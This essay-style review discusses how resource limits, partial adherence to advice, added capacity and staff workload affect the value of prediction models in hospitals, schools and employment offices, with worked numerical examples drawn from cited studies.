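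In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) use the term *realized net benefit* for the benefit a model can achieve within a resource limit. They give formulas for calculating it before a hospital starts using the model. In one of their examples, a model is used to admit patients to intensive care when only three beds are free, and correctly identifying a fourth patient brings no benefit once those beds are full.

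They call this an absolute constraint. The constraint becomes relative if the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Converting beds recovers some of the lost benefit, but an unnecessary admission does more harm when it postpones someone's operation. For example, doctors might put a patient with a 20% risk in a free intensive care bed, but require a 50% risk before they convert a surgical bed. On the net benefit scale, an unnecessary admission to a converted bed would count four times as much as one to a free bed. A hospital that does this calculation early might find that it should arrange convertible beds before it buys the model.

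### Advice that staff follow only some of the time

Designers usually choose the recommendation that would be best if staff always followed it. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) instead look for the recommendation that gives the best results when staff sometimes do what they would have done without it.

Suppose a doctor's usual treatment is worth 2 on some scale of benefit to the patient. The software can recommend a treatment worth 10, which doctors adopt 30% of the time, or one worth 7, which they adopt 80% of the time.

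| Recommended treatment | Calculation | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10, followed 30% of the time | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 | 4.4 |
| Worth 7, followed 80% of the time | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 | 6.0 |

Recommending the weaker treatment does more good unless doctors follow advice to use the stronger one more than half the time. This is true only because doctors follow the two recommendations at different rates. If they followed 30% of recommendations for either treatment, recommending the stronger one would do more good, by 4.4 to 3.5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that an adherence rate that is the same for every recommendation never changes the best advice for one-off decisions.

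Partial compliance can change the best advice when one decision leads to another. Suppose keeping a patient in hospital is worth 10. Sending her home early with daily nursing visits is worth 12, but sending her home without the visits is worth nothing. If staff follow each step 70% of the time, recommending early discharge gives an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 12, or about 8.9, which is less than the 10 they would get without the software. Recommending early discharge is better only if staff follow each step more than 83% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that losses of this kind can be arbitrarily large.

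In the simulations, the size of the loss depended heavily on what people did when they ignored the advice. In a simplified medical example, software designed as if doctors always followed its advice lost up to 6.5% of the achievable benefit when doctors habitually gave a low dose, but almost none when they habitually gave a high dose.

The method takes adherence as given and does not account for why staff depart from the advice. Suppose doctors adopt the treatment worth 10 only 30% of the time because only 30% of clinics have the equipment for it, and those clinics always use it. The software could recommend that treatment to those clinics and the treatment worth 7 to the rest. If the other clinics follow that advice 80% of the time, the average benefit rises to 7.2. In this example, knowing which clinics have the equipment therefore raises the average benefit more than knowing the average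 adherence rate.

### Hiding the best option

Adjusting advice to what staff will accept may entrench poor habits. If doctors avoid the better treatment only because it is unfamiliar, software that stops recommending it gives them no chance to see it work, so they will keep avoiding it. Patients whose doctors would have followed the recommendation also miss out on the better treatment because other doctors would have rejected it.

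Many people seem to prefer more effective advice even when fewer users would follow it. In *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020) asked Americans online which of two pieces of advice an app should show. In one scenario, a driver was trying to catch a flight. An odd-looking detour had a 90% chance of success, but only 15% of users would take it. A more direct route had a 15% chance, and 90% would take it. Across this and three other scenarios, 80.5% of the 817 participants in the analysis preferred the more effective advice.

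But with either choice, about 14% of all users would catch their flight, since 90% of 15% is the same as 15% of 90%. The participants therefore did not have to decide whether to accept a worse average result, such as 4.4 instead of 6.0, to keep showing the best option. They were also considering advice to people about their own lives, whereas a doctor who rejects a recommendation does so on a patient's behalf.

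Software can often avoid the dilemma by showing both options. It could recommend the treatment worth 7 and mention the better one for clinics that have the equipment. This takes a little more of the doctor's attention, but the organisation can still learn how often doctors want the better treatment and cannot provide it.

### Better predictions or more capacity

A hospital with money to spend could improve its model or pay for more reviews. In the earlier example, if a new model placed six ill patients in the top 15 instead of five, 12 reviews would find 4.8 ill patients instead of 4. Adding six reviews with the existing model would raise the number to 5.2. The better purchase depends on whether the new model costs less than the extra 90 minutes of nursing time a day.

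Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, analyses this choice for a programme that can help only a small share of the people who might benefit. In the main version of the model, the total benefit, averaged over the whole population, is:

benefit = αμ + γσh

The programme can serve a share α of the population, and the people it serves gain μ on average. Individual gains have a standard deviation of σ, and the predictions explain a share γ² of the variation. The last term, h, is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff for receiving help. A lottery for places would achieve αμ, and prediction adds the rest.

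When places are scarce, h is small, so better predictions improve the outcome for only a few people. But an extra place gives somebody the whole benefit of the programme. Perdomo's prediction-access ratio is the gain from a small expansion divided by the gain from an equally small increase in γ, and it is roughly γ ÷ α.

Suppose a tutoring programme has places for 2% of pupils and its predictions explain 4% of the variation in how much pupils gain. Then γ is 0.2 and the ratio is about 10, so expanding from 2% to 3% of pupils would do about ten times as much good as raising γ from 0.20 to 0.21. Expansion is the better choice unless it costs more than about ten times as much as that improvement in prediction.

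This conclusion holds only if the help benefits most people, planners know the costs, and the statistical model describes the real situation well. The simple ratio also applies only when capacity is below about 5% of the population. Tutoring may meet these conditions, and so may treatment places in Virginia if treatment helps most offenders. Sepsis alerts and child-protection visits fit less well because unnecessary antibiotics and investigations can do harm. Perdomo's predictions estimate how much each person would gain from help, whereas most tools in these cases predict only who is at risk.

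*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines a related question using records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. The researchers' model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical of such predictions. To reach three-quarters of those at high risk, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers.

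A much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, reduced the share of high-risk people found by only 1–8%. An office could make up the difference by screening more people. In the researchers' theoretical analysis, small improvements in prediction matter most when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything, and most real systems fall between the two. Their measure counts the people an office finds but does not show whether the office has anything useful to offer them.

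A large improvement in prediction can still be worthwhile. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models for choosing which hospital patients should get help to avoid readmission. The model that used laboratory results had an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the model without them, where 0.5 is chance. Staff saw about the same number of patients with either model, but the more accurate one predicted many more readmissions and saved more money. This is consistent with Perdomo, whose ratio compares small changes and depends on their cost. If the laboratory results are already in the patient's record, using them may be much cheaper than hiring staff.

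### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its early warning system in 2012 to address racial disparities in achievement and raise graduation rates among underserved pupils, according to Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues. The system used roughly 40 facts about each pupil, Perdomo notes. The weak or absent effects that Liu and colleagues mention do not by themselves show whether teachers ignored the predictions, had no time to act on them, or gave help that did not work.

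This makes Wisconsin weak evidence that extra capacity is worth more than better prediction, though it does suggest that a prediction alone may achieve little. To compare the two, a state could randomly assign schools to receive the scores, an extra counsellor, both or neither.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that early warning systems in Wisconsin schools can deliver much of their value without predicting each pupil's risk. A state could instead direct help to whole schools. If 40% of pupils at one school are at risk and 5% at another, a counsellor at the first school will meet many pupils who need help even if she chooses them at random.

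Similarly, *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a theoretical result that choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. But the paper also cites a study of eviction prevention in which contacting individuals at risk worked substantially better than targeting neighbourhoods. It concludes that no general theory can determine what planners should invest in, so they should compare the options using their own data.

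### How checking advice lengthens queues

Staff need time to check advice as well as to carry it out. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models an online clinic using assumed rather than measured figures. A doctor can confirm an AI diagnosis in five minutes or make her own in ten. Confirmed AI diagnoses are right 90% of the time, and independent ones 95%.

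If 50 patients an hour contact the clinic, it needs at least five doctors to confirm AI diagnoses or nine to make independent ones. With fewer, the queue would keep growing. Even above the minimum, delays rise sharply once doctors are busy more than about 80% of the time.

A clinic with five doctors who only confirm diagnoses is already past that point, at 83%. By Xiao's formula, patients wait just under 4 minutes on average. If the doctors make an independent diagnosis in one case in ten, the average consultation lengthens from 5 minutes to 5.5 and the wait rises to nearly 11 minutes. If they do so in one case in five, the average consultation takes 6 minutes. Five doctors can then see exactly 50 patients an hour, which leaves no spare capacity to recover from a busy spell, so the queue grows without limit.

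An employer who plans staffing on the assumption that doctors will confirm the AI's advice makes careful checking almost impossible, whatever the official policy on human oversight. Making doctors more responsible for errors would not solve this. In Xiao's model, doctors switch to independent diagnosis once they bear more than 60% of the cost of a mistake, and a clinic with only five doctors would then be overwhelmed. The case for hiring more doctors rests on Xiao's assumption that they are more accurate than the AI. If that is no longer true at a clinic, it has less reason to ask for an independent diagnosis in every case.

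Qi and Wang also model workers who divide limited capacity among projects they do with an AI system. Workers who overrate the AI put too little effort into each project, so a more capable AI can make overall results worse. Workers who underrate it spend too long on each project and complete fewer. Their performance still improves as the AI does, but more slowly. The model does not cover queues, but it shows why an organisation cannot set staffing levels from the AI's accuracy alone.

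### Ignoring advice or following it too readily

Evidence on how overloaded staff respond to advice is mixed. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins and NYU Langone responded less to an alert when they had received others, but Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency suggests that busy people may also follow more of a system's mistakes. The research Qi and Wang review also includes both people who resist algorithms and people who rely on them too much, but most of it does not isolate the effect of workload.

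One possible explanation is that busy people choose whichever response takes less work. A doctor can dismiss many drug alerts with a click, but acting on one may mean going back to change a prescription. In Allegheny County, overriding a high-risk recommendation took more work than accepting it. If this explanation is right, a heavier workload would lead to more overrides in the hospital and fewer in the county, at least until the county ran short of caseworkers.

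Organisations could test this mostly with records they already have. For each recommendation, they would need to know how many other recommendations were waiting, what the staff member did and whether the advice turned out to be right. If staff reject more good advice on busy days, the organisation should send fewer recommendations or add staff. If they accept more bad advice on those days, it should set aside time to check the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.
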